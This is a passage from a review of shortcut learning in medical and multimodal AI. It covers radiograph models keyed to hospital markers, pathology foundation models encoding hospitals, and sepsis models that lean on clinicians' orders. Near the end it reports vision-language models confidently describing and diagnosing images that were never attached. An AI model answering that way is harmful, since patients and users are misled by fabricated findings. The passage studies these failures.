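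In the same paper, Badgeley and colleagues got the opposite result when they repeated the matching on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random controls and after full matching, so it did not depend on any of the matched variables. Adelaide had recorded fewer variables, and the model could in principle have used one that nobody matched. But to keep an AUC of 0.99, such a variable would have to separate broken hips from intact ones almost perfectly, and at Mount Sinai all the care-process variables together reached only 0.89. It is much more likely that Gale and colleagues' model detected fractures from the bone itself.

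Reliance on context is therefore avoidable, at least for this diagnosis, but we can't tell from the comparison what made the difference. The Adelaide patients all came from an emergency department, and 12% had a fracture. Gale and colleagues had twice as many training images and partly checked the labels by hand. They also trained a network to find the hip joint, cropped the radiograph around it, and kept the crop at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Badgeley and colleagues suspect that cropping helped by removing hospital marks near the edges. But cropping can't have removed every trace of the hospital if these traces are spread across the picture, as they seem to be in chest radiographs. The extra resolution may have mattered more, because it made the fracture easier to see.

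### COVID-19 datasets with a separate source for each label

In 2020, many research groups built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, often taking the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another. A network trained on such data can get every training label right by learning which collection each image came from. The hospital system alone could not predict every label in Zech and colleagues' datasets, because even the most skewed one had at least a few pneumonia cases from each system.

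In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way to see what they would learn. They used 408 COVID-positive radiographs that others had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did very well on unseen images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from the Valencia region of Spain.

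A loss like this can have causes other than reliance on context, and the researchers tested two of them. The first was the size of the network, but simpler networks lost as much. The second was that published figures tend to show obvious disease, while the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test and may have had clear lungs. The loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

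DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images, where the positive and negative cases were better matched because they came from the same region. The networks again did well on internal test images and badly on external ones. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times, and the networks could apparently use these differences to tell the two groups apart.

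DeGrave and colleagues identified some of the cues by altering radiographs. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbones up to the top border of the image also raised the predicted odds, because patients in the two collections sat or stood differently. These tests are stronger evidence of reliance on context than the loss of performance in Spain, because the prediction changed when only the context did.

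The networks could have learned the real signs of disease, because the radiographs contained them as well as the context. The researchers trained a second kind of network to redraw negative radiographs so that they resembled positive ones, and it made the lungs cloudier as well as changing the markers.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of the performance disappeared on outside images, and that part of the rest may come from context that both collections share. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in either collection, so an external test could miss their reliance on such cues. This reasoning counts all of the lost performance as context, but real signs of disease can also be harder for a network to recognise in images from an unfamiliar scanner,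 so the share that came from the disease is uncertain.

Other researchers have looked for such cues in the data without training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If one of these networks can separate positive from negative cases, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive images. The two findings are compatible because DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from elsewhere, and because images with similar sharpness and contrast can still differ in markers or posture.

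### Signs of treatment

Some context comes from treatment given after the diagnosis. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a plastic tube that is easy to see on a radiograph. Zech and colleagues point out that many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax already show a drain. A network trained on these images could learn to find drains, which is easier than finding a faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung.

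A model that detects pneumothorax by looking for a chest drain would recognise patients whom doctors have already treated. In an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain, it might miss the ones who need help. As with portable scanners, testing the model on data from other hospitals might not reveal this, since hospitals everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues raised this possibility but did not measure it. It could be checked by comparing the model's sensitivity on patients with and without a drain, but if a dataset's only label is "pneumothorax", somebody has to look through the images and label the drains first.

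### Race as a decodable attribute

Networks can also recognise things in a medical image that no radiologist knows how to see. In 2022, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Olsen reports in the news article *Study: AI deep learning models can predict race from imaging results* that the networks could do this from chest X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, and that differences in disease or anatomy did not account for it. One network could still predict race after the researchers filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

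This shows that race can be decoded from the images, but not that a network trained to find disease uses it. Gichoya told Emory University (2022) that if a model began to rely on race and made errors specific to one race, radiologists would not be able to tell. A doctor who sees a drain can guess that the model detected it too, but can't do the same for a cue that people can't perceive.

The paper by Gichoya and colleagues also cites earlier work on chest X-ray models that would wrongly label more Black women than White men as healthy. Unequal errors are serious whatever their cause, but they don't prove that a model uses race. For example, patients in one group may reach the hospital at a different stage of the disease. The network for detecting enlarged hearts that Brown and colleagues tested is one of the few cases with some evidence that a model uses a patient trait, as well as evidence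 that the trait can be decoded from it.

### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Most of these networks learned from labelled images of one or a few diseases. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that learns general features from a huge collection of images, usually without labels. In pathology, the images are microscope scans of tissue, cut into small patches. The foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and researchers train a small classifier on these numbers to make a particular diagnosis.

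Laboratories slice, stain and scan tissue differently, and each step affects how the resulting image looks. Training without labels rewards a model for capturing any pattern that recurs in the images, whether it comes from a tumour or a stain. A larger and more varied collection might teach a model to ignore the stain, but the training doesn't require it to.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, examined 20 of these models and found that hospital differences affected all of them. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' output with 88% to 98% accuracy. BIFOLD also describes a classifier that had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and so confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as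 normal. Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that develops a pathology foundation model and uses the study's benchmark to promote it, but other groups have found similar hospital signatures.

An earlier study by de Jong and colleagues, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), examined which patches a model places close together. Among a patch's 50 nearest neighbours, cancer type mattered more than hospital in only one of the models, Virchow2. According to the summary of the study in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), classification errors could also be traced to misleading patches from the same hospital.

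Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, developed a finer measure of the same competition. For each patch, they find the five nearest patches with the same diagnosis from other hospitals and the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital. They then compare the average distances:

margin = (distance to same hospital, different diagnosis − distance to same diagnosis, different hospital) / (sum of the two distances)

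A positive margin means the diagnosis affects the model's representation of that patch more than the hospital does, and a negative margin means the opposite. A margin of 0.20 means the misleading patches are 1.5 times as far away as the helpful ones.

The main test used 20,400 patches of lymph-node tissue, labelled as tumour or normal. From the output of each of the 20 models, a simple classifier could identify both tumours, with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%, and the hospital a patch came from, with 91% to 100%. But the typical margin ranged from 0.20 in the best models to −0.44 in the worst, and was positive in 13 of the 20. In every model, the hospital mattered more than the tissue type for some patches, from 9% of them in GenBio-PathFM to 99% in Hibou-L.

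*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that features encode the hospital and scanner more prominently than biology. Grisi and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too broad for the best current models. Which signal is more prominent also depends on the task. Only one model had a negative typical margin on the first of two other tissue sets, and none did on the second.

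DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs, had a margin of 0.05, higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models. It was worse at recognising tumours than nearly all of them, but it also revealed less about the hospital. Training on tissue images seems to have taught some models about laboratories as well as disease.

### From signature to diagnosis

To test whether these signatures affect diagnoses, Grisi and colleagues used a design much like the engineered-prevalence experiment for pneumonia. They trained classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were unrelated, then increased the correlation in steps until the hospital fully determined the diagnosis. They measured how much accuracy fell on a test set in which the hospital did not predict the diagnosis.

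Accuracy fell less for models with higher margins. On test images from the training hospitals, the rank correlation between a model's margin and how well it kept its accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets (1 would mean identical rankings). On images from other sources, where unfamiliar tissue and equipment also affect accuracy, the correlation was 0.64 to 0.85.

The researchers repeated the experiment with four models that summarise a whole slide, using prostate biopsies from two hospitals. Averaged over the range of correlations between hospital and diagnosis, the classifiers lost between 6.5% and 24.5% of the above-chance accuracy they had when the two were unrelated. The choice of foundation model can therefore change the loss almost fourfold, even though the hospital could be identified almost perfectly from the summaries of all four.

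Decodability is still useful for comparing models. Among the 20 patch models, those whose output revealed the hospital more accurately tended to have lower margins, with a rank correlation of −0.94. We can learn little about a single model from a probe that identifies the hospital with 95% accuracy, but the difference between 95% and nearly 100% can indicate which of two models is riskier.

Part of a hospital's signature in its images comes from the scanner. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) took lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals and clustered them by the similarity of their representations in a model called Phikon-v2. They then compared the clusters with the known labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.46 with the hospital and 0.00 with whether the tissue contained cancer.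 The three hospitals that used the same scanner formed one cluster, and the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. After further training designed to reduce these differences, agreement was 0.01 with the hospital and 0.67 with cancer, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for that training. The researchers work at Waiv, the company that publishes the modified model, but the result suggests that the information about cancer was already present and the scanner had been masking it.

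*The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve pathology foundation models with older convolutional networks under eleven realistic changes to the images. The foundation models were consistently more robust and transferred better to different data, but increasing model size beyond medium brought little further gain.

The main findings from older work on radiographs still hold for pathology. Models can identify where an image came from, and classifiers use that information when it helps predict the labels in the training data. The best models are now much less affected by this than the worst, and their information about the hospital rarely outweighs their information about the disease. It would be rash to assume the same progress for chest radiographs, because the 2026 audit by Lotfinia and colleagues did not measure whether its systems picked up on the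 hospital or the scanner.

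## What do models of health records learn from clinicians' behaviour?

A hospital's electronic health record contains measurements of the patient, such as temperature and blood results. It also records what staff did, such as which tests they ordered and at what hour, and which drugs they gave.

Suppose a doctor worries that a feverish patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. The doctor orders a test for lactate, which often rises in septic patients. Even before the result comes back, the patient is more likely than average to have sepsis, because someone who examined them suspected it. The fever is target evidence because the infection produces it, but the order is context because an infection leads to an order only if a clinician notices that something is wrong. A model that relies on orders therefore depends on clinicians noticing first.

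### The timing of laboratory tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well a laboratory test's result and its timing predict survival. They studied 272 common tests, using the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year. They counted patients as having survived if the hospitals' records listed them as alive three years after that year ended.

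Their main example is the white blood cell count. An abnormally high count can indicate an infection or leukaemia, and a low one bone marrow failure. Among patients whose count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormal, with 93.0% surviving after a low count and 91.4% after a high one.

The gap between tests mattered even more. Only 78.9% of patients survived if their count was normal but came less than a day after a previous test. Among patients who had gone at least a year without the test, 97.4% survived after a low count and 95.3% after a high one. Doctors seldom order this test at night, or twice within a day, unless they think the patient is ill. Patients tested at 4 am are also usually in a hospital bed already, but this explained only part of the link between the hour and survival.

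For 233 of the 272 tests, simply having had the test was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. They were less likely to die for the other 22, which included tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, such as cholesterol.

Agniel and colleagues compared how well test results and test timing predicted survival, using 210 tests that many patients had had at least twice. For each test, one model received two results and any flags marking them as high or low. Another received the hour and weekday when each result was recorded and the interval between them. Both models also received the patient's age, sex and race. For 36 tests, neither results nor timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than results did for 118 of the other 174 tests (68%,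 or 56% of all 210). For 127 tests, a model given both results and timing did better than a model given only one of them, so timing usually adds to the results instead of replacing them.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept these models simple, and each used only one kind of test. Doctors and larger models can combine dozens of results, so the comparison doesn't show that timing predicts survival better than physiology as a whole. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day, so the hour of a test may carry a little biological information.

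### Predicting outcomes from hospital charges

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) trained models on what staff did, without any measurements of the patient. It calls data "clinician-initiated" if the data exists because a clinician made a decision, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test that is not routine for that kind of patient. Test results and routine orders are not clinician-initiated. An order for a blood test therefore counts if a worried doctor placed it at night, but not if every patient on the ward had the test that morning.

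The researchers used charges for 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. Charges are the itemised records that hospitals use to prepare bills. They list tests and treatments but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. One heart-attack patient's first-day charges include a heart tracing, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, and a bed with heart monitoring. A doctor could guess the diagnosis from this list without seeing any results.

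Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues gave the models each patient's demographic and admission details and all charges up to the end of the first calendar day. They compared these models with published ones that used full records from two hospitals, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

| Outcome | AUC from charges and admission details | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
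| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe these results as close. For deaths this is generous, because an AUC of 0.89 means ranking 11% of pairs wrongly, more than twice the full-record model's 5%. But the models trained on charges had less data. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm, they had half an hour of data, while the full-record models had 24 hours for every patient and were also tuned to each of their two hospitals.

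The two sets of models were also trained on different patients in different hospitals, and the researchers did not train a model on test results and vital signs alone. Their experiment therefore shows that a model could predict these outcomes fairly well from staff actions, but, like any context-only baseline, it does not show that the full-record models do so. The charges also include both routine and deliberate orders, and nobody can tell from a single charge which kind of order it was for.

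Another experiment suggests that what a clinician's action indicates depends on the patient. A model trained only on heart-attack patients predicted their outcomes better than a model trained on all admissions, despite having far fewer examples. An order for a heart scan, for instance, may be standard for a heart attack but a sign of trouble in a patient admitted with a broken leg.

A model that learns from orders can also mislead the doctor who places them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. The model may still give a high risk score because the test was ordered. The doctor may then investigate further to explain the score, which changes the pattern of care that the model learned from. Even when the score is right, a doctor who treats it as a second opinion may be counting their own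 suspicion twice. The researchers see more use for such models in planning staff and beds, where a model can help even if it adds nothing to what doctors already know about a patient.

### Sepsis alerts before and after doctors act

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals want software that warns staff before they notice it themselves. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies health-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. One of its inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect an infection.

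Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly. About one in 38 hospitalisations with an alert therefore involved a septic patient whose treatment was late.

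The disagreement with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic identified sepsis by billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, though he says its analysis was not wrong.

An AUC of 0.63 may still overstate how useful the alerts are, because an evaluation can include predictions made after doctors have started to act. *Evaluation of sepsis prediction models before onset of treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version of the model with and without those predictions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance,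 without the predictions that followed the first sign of treatment planning.

Reliance on doctors' actions may not explain the whole drop. Doctors probably start treatment soonest in the most obvious cases, so the remaining predictions may be harder. Yang and colleagues also warn that excluding predictions changes the mix of patients and the share who have sepsis, so the difference between the two AUCs does not measure how much clinical judgement contributed. Whatever the cause, an AUC of 0.47 is still alarming for a tool meant to give early warning.

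Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and hospitals train it further on their own past patients. Two evaluations from 2026 tested it both before patients met the criteria for sepsis and before there were signs that clinicians had recognised the sepsis. The table compares their results with the result for the early version. The figures use Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition of sepsis, except possibly those from Kamran and colleagues, for which Yang and colleagues do not specify the definition.

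| Version and evaluation | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before signs of recognition | Sign of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, Kamran and colleagues | 0.62 | 0.47 | First evidence of treatment planning |
| Second version, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.90 | First antibiotic, lactate or culture order |
| Second version, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 0.75 | First lactate order |

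In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems. The model's AUC hardly fell when they moved the time cut-off back to the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, the typical correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. The new version therefore seems much less dependent on doctors' suspicions. False alarms were still common, since only 13% to 26% of patients flagged at that threshold had sepsis.

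Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group. For Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they kept only predictions made before an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they already dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics. Keeping only predictions made before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75, but a measure that depends on how common sepsis is among the patients tested rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Sepsis was therefore probably more common in the remaining sample, so the two AUCs describe different groups of patients.

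The overall AUC of 0.89 also depends on which patients were in the test. About 68% of them went home from the emergency department, and they accounted for only 6% of the sepsis cases. Ranking patients only by whether they went home would give an AUC of about 0.82. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the model's AUC was 0.75. Much of the overall AUC therefore seems to come from distinguishing patients who are well enough to go home from those who are not. Whether a patient went home is not a fair baseline for the model, though, because staff often decide on admission after the early predictions, and sepsis is one reason to admit someone.

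The labels themselves depend on what clinicians do, and no time limit can fix that problem. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, and Wong, Currey and colleagues inferred suspicion from a culture order combined with antibiotics. A septic patient whose infection nobody suspected would count as free of sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. A model can also do well partly by predicting when doctors will order cultures and antibiotics.

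Both versions remain in use. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations used the first version and 78 the second in May 2025. By August 2025, the second had reached 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, but over 100 organisations still used the first. When a meta-analysis raised concerns about Epic's prediction tools, the company told TechTarget that most of the studies covered first-generation models. It also cited the validation at four health systems in support of its current sepsis model, but neither point helps hospitals that still run the first version.

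### The clock in intensive care

The Epic evaluations show when the alerts work, but not how much the patient's measurements contribute to them. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured this for other models, using public intensive-care records from PhysioNet's 2019 sepsis prediction challenge. At each hour of a stay, the models predicted whether the recorded onset of sepsis would fall within the next 12 hours. Hendel scored them by AUC on patients not in the training data.

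| Information given to the model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hour of stay | 0.728 |
| Hour of stay and measurement counts | 0.761 |
| Hour of stay, measurement counts and current clinical values | 0.779 |

The measurement counts record how often staff measured each variable, such as heart rate, in the previous six hours, but not the results. Adding the clinical values to a context-only baseline, which used these counts and the hour of stay, raised the AUC by only 0.018 (range 0.008 to 0.026). A model that used the clinical values and the counts but not the hour of stay had an AUC of 0.681, lower than the hour of stay alone. The hour of stay alone also did better than this model within each of the two hospital systems that supplied the data.

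A patient still in intensive care on the fifth day is there because they remain ill and because staff have decided not to move them, so the hour of stay reflects both the illness and the care. The number of measurements depends more directly on staff, although it can reflect hospital routine as much as concern about the patient.

The 0.018 gain from clinical values might understate how useful physiology is for predicting sepsis. The last model in the table received only the values from the current hour, so it could not track a rising temperature or use a blood result from that morning. When Hendel filled each gap with the patient's last known value, the AUC without the clock rose to 0.732, but he does not report what these filled-in values add once a model has the clock. The result also covers only one dataset and one 12-hour window. Still, a score of 0.75 on such data is not evidence that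 a sepsis model learned anything from the patient's body, since a model given only a clock and a tally of measurements scores slightly higher.

### Leakage and dependence on clinical judgement

Leakage means training or testing a model with information that would not be available when it makes its prediction, so using an order that is already in the record is not leakage. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms, including temporal leaks, which use later data to predict an earlier event, and outcome leaks, which put information about the outcome among the inputs. Diagnosis codes that staff finalise after discharge can cause both. For example, a model might predict sepsis on a patient's second day using a code that someone assigned after the patient went home. That code was not available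 on the second day, and it contains information about the diagnosis the model is supposed to predict.

Temporal leaks can be harder to spot. A database may file a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it hours later. To prevent such leaks, researchers have to reconstruct what the record contained at the moment of each prediction. The reconstructed record would still include a lactate order placed at 4 am for any prediction made after then.

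Information can also leak between the training and test sets, as Hendel's experiments show. When the last known value fills each gap, the same numbers repeat from hour to hour and make the patient easier to recognise. A classifier could tell whether two records came from the same patient with an AUC of 0.993, up from 0.916 without filling. Filling the gaps appeared to improve sepsis prediction by 0.163 when a patient's hours were split between the training and test data, but by only 0.046 when each patient was entirely in one set. The inflation disappeared when training included only a patient's earlier hours, and only those whose outcomes were already known by the time of the test. Recognising a patient therefore inflates the score only when the test lets the model benefit from it in a way that real use would not.

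Yang and colleagues argue that a model can pass every leakage check and still be no help before clinicians have recognised the problem. A leakage check tests whether each input existed when the model made its prediction, but not why it existed. If a doctor ordered a test because they already suspected sepsis, the order will be missing earlier, when a warning would be most useful. Good performance with the order is therefore no evidence that the model would perform well without it.

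Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders a lactate test. The model raises an alert at 11:00 because of the order, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 14:00. In an evaluation based on those criteria, the alert counts as three hours' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis an hour before the alert. The model used no data recorded after the alert, so a check for leakage of future data would not detect the problem.

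Deleting the orders from the data may not solve the problem, because a worried clinician also takes the patient's blood pressure more often, and those extra readings stay in the record. Yang and colleagues instead propose that researchers choose in advance an observable sign that clinicians have recognised the condition, such as the first relevant order or the first note that mentions a suspicion. The researchers would then score only the predictions made before that sign, and repeat the analysis with other plausible signs. No sign is perfect, since a lactate test may be part of routine screening and a doctor may suspect sepsis well before writing it down. A good result therefore shows only that the model predicts the outcome before the chosen sign, not necessarily before the doctor first suspected it.

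Some developers may want to make the stronger claim that a model detected a deterioration before the staff did. For this claim, Yang and colleagues ask for an independent judgement of when the deterioration first became recognisable. Reviewers could read the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing later events or the model's output. An alert would count as early recognition if it came after the deterioration became recognisable but before the sign that clinicians had noticed it. An alert that came before the deterioration was recognisable would be a forecast.

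Their paper proposes this method without testing it, and reviewing records this way takes a lot of expert time. The simpler check scores only the predictions made before there is a sign that clinicians have recognised the condition. Under this check, the AUC of the early Epic model fell by 0.15, but that of the second version fell by only about 0.02 at the four health systems. A leakage check would not have made either result clear.

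*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in limiting what a model can learn from clinicians. To test AI systems on medical decisions, the researchers replay hospital cases step by step and release each finding only once clinicians could have known it. The systems never see the clinicians' assessments, plans or diagnoses. If the timing of an event is uncertain, the researchers release it on the latest plausible day, so that mistakes withhold information rather than leak it. But the replay has results only for tests performed in the real case, so the list of available results can still reveal what the clinicians suspected.

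## When do language and vision-language models answer from prior knowledge instead of the input?

A language model learns from much of the public web, while a sepsis model can learn only the associations in its training records. The language model can therefore often guess the answer to a question without the document or image the question is about.

Researchers first found this problem in smaller, single-task models, such as the natural language inference models that could guess the answer from the hypothesis alone. Visual question answering models, which answer questions about images, have the same weakness. Most bananas are yellow, so a model can usually answer "What colour is the banana?" from the question alone.

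### Passages that contradict stored knowledge

In a text-only model, a passage in the prompt can conflict with the knowledge stored in the model's weights. Researchers can create such a conflict by changing a name in the passage. For example, if an edited passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and the user asks where the tower stands according to the passage, the right answer is "Rome", and an answer of "Paris" comes from prior knowledge.

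*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings on conflicts between a model's memory and its input before turning to images. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models relied too much on memory when a passage contained substituted names. Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were receptive to conflicting evidence when it was coherent. The findings may differ because changing one name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer, which makes it weaker evidence than a consistent false account. For example, a passage that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome may still mention the Seine.

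### Answering questions about missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six widely used benchmarks, two of them based on video, and put the questions to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. They left the prompts unchanged, so the models still received instructions to answer from an image. For each model and benchmark, they calculated:

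mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and were highest in medicine.

This ratio overstates how much the models get from the text, because it also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 75% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%. Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy). The last column of the table corrects for guessing by subtracting the accuracy expected by chance (25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the others) from the accuracies with and without images before dividing.

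| Benchmark and model | Accuracy without images (%) | Accuracy with images (%) | Mirage score (%) | Score corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
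| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 | 25 |

After the correction, the models still achieved between a quarter and nearly two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without an image. This is surprising for MMMU-Pro, whose designers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. But Gemini-3-Pro had both the highest accuracy with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Images more than doubled its accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. These results, from Asadi and colleagues' own counts, contradict their statement that accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them for every model and benchmark.

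### What a high mirage score says about the benchmark

To measure how much the questions alone reveal about the answers, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest radiographs from the ReXVQA benchmark, leaving out the radiographs. On a private test set, it did better than every leading vision-language model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The small model had an advantage because it had trained on questions from the same benchmark. Still, a high score on this test is poor evidence of visual skill, since a model can get one without processing the images.

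Clues to the answer can include unlikely wrong options and facts about which diseases are common. Benchmark questions written by language models can contain patterns that people don't notice. A model may also have seen the test questions during training, since most benchmarks are public. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about that benchmark.

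Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check may miss some of these questions. GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when the prompt mentioned the missing image than when it didn't. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model switches to a more cautious way of answering when told to guess, although they did not examine its internal workings.

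Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which deletes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without an image. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions in the three benchmarks. Luck would account for many of these deletions. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of questions with five options and 58% of questions with four. B-Clean also keeps the questions the models guessed wrong, including those with misleading wording. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4%, which is worse than chance, on the remaining MicroVQA questions even when given the images. B-Clean can help compare the models used in the cleaning, as Asadi and colleagues intend, but the scores after cleaning don't measure how well those models interpret images.

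A high mirage score does not prove that a model ignores images when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) explains that nobody can tell directly from an answer whether the model ignored the image, so comparing answers with and without the image is only a proxy. Swapping the image, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with chest radiographs, is a more direct test.

### Descriptions of images that do not exist

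Asadi and colleagues separately measured how often models answer as if they had seen an image, using 200 questions about images with none attached. Every model they tested answered more than 60% of the questions, on average, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models answered this way 90% to 100% of the time. One answer gave a car's number plate, and another said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd.

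A model can invent a medical image and diagnose a disease from it. Gemini-3-Pro received 200 requests for each of five kinds of medical image, such as a brain scan or a photograph of a mole, with a false note that an image was attached. It diagnosed diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. If an upload fails without warning, a patient could therefore receive a diagnosis based on no image.

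Later studies have tested more models, but they measure unsupported answers rather than the ratio of accuracies, so their figures can't be compared with the 70% to 80% above. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that 14 vision-language models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence in 57.3% to 75.0% of cases. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), ten models answered 45.0% to 88.2% of questions that came with a blank or wrong image. The paper attributes this to training that never teaches models how to respond to such inputs. Additional training reduced the rates to between 2.9% and 18.1%, but the models then declined some questions with valid images.

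### Familiar answers to altered images

A model may also fall back on prior knowledge when the image contradicts it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on altered pictures of familiar things, such as a dog with a fifth leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly.

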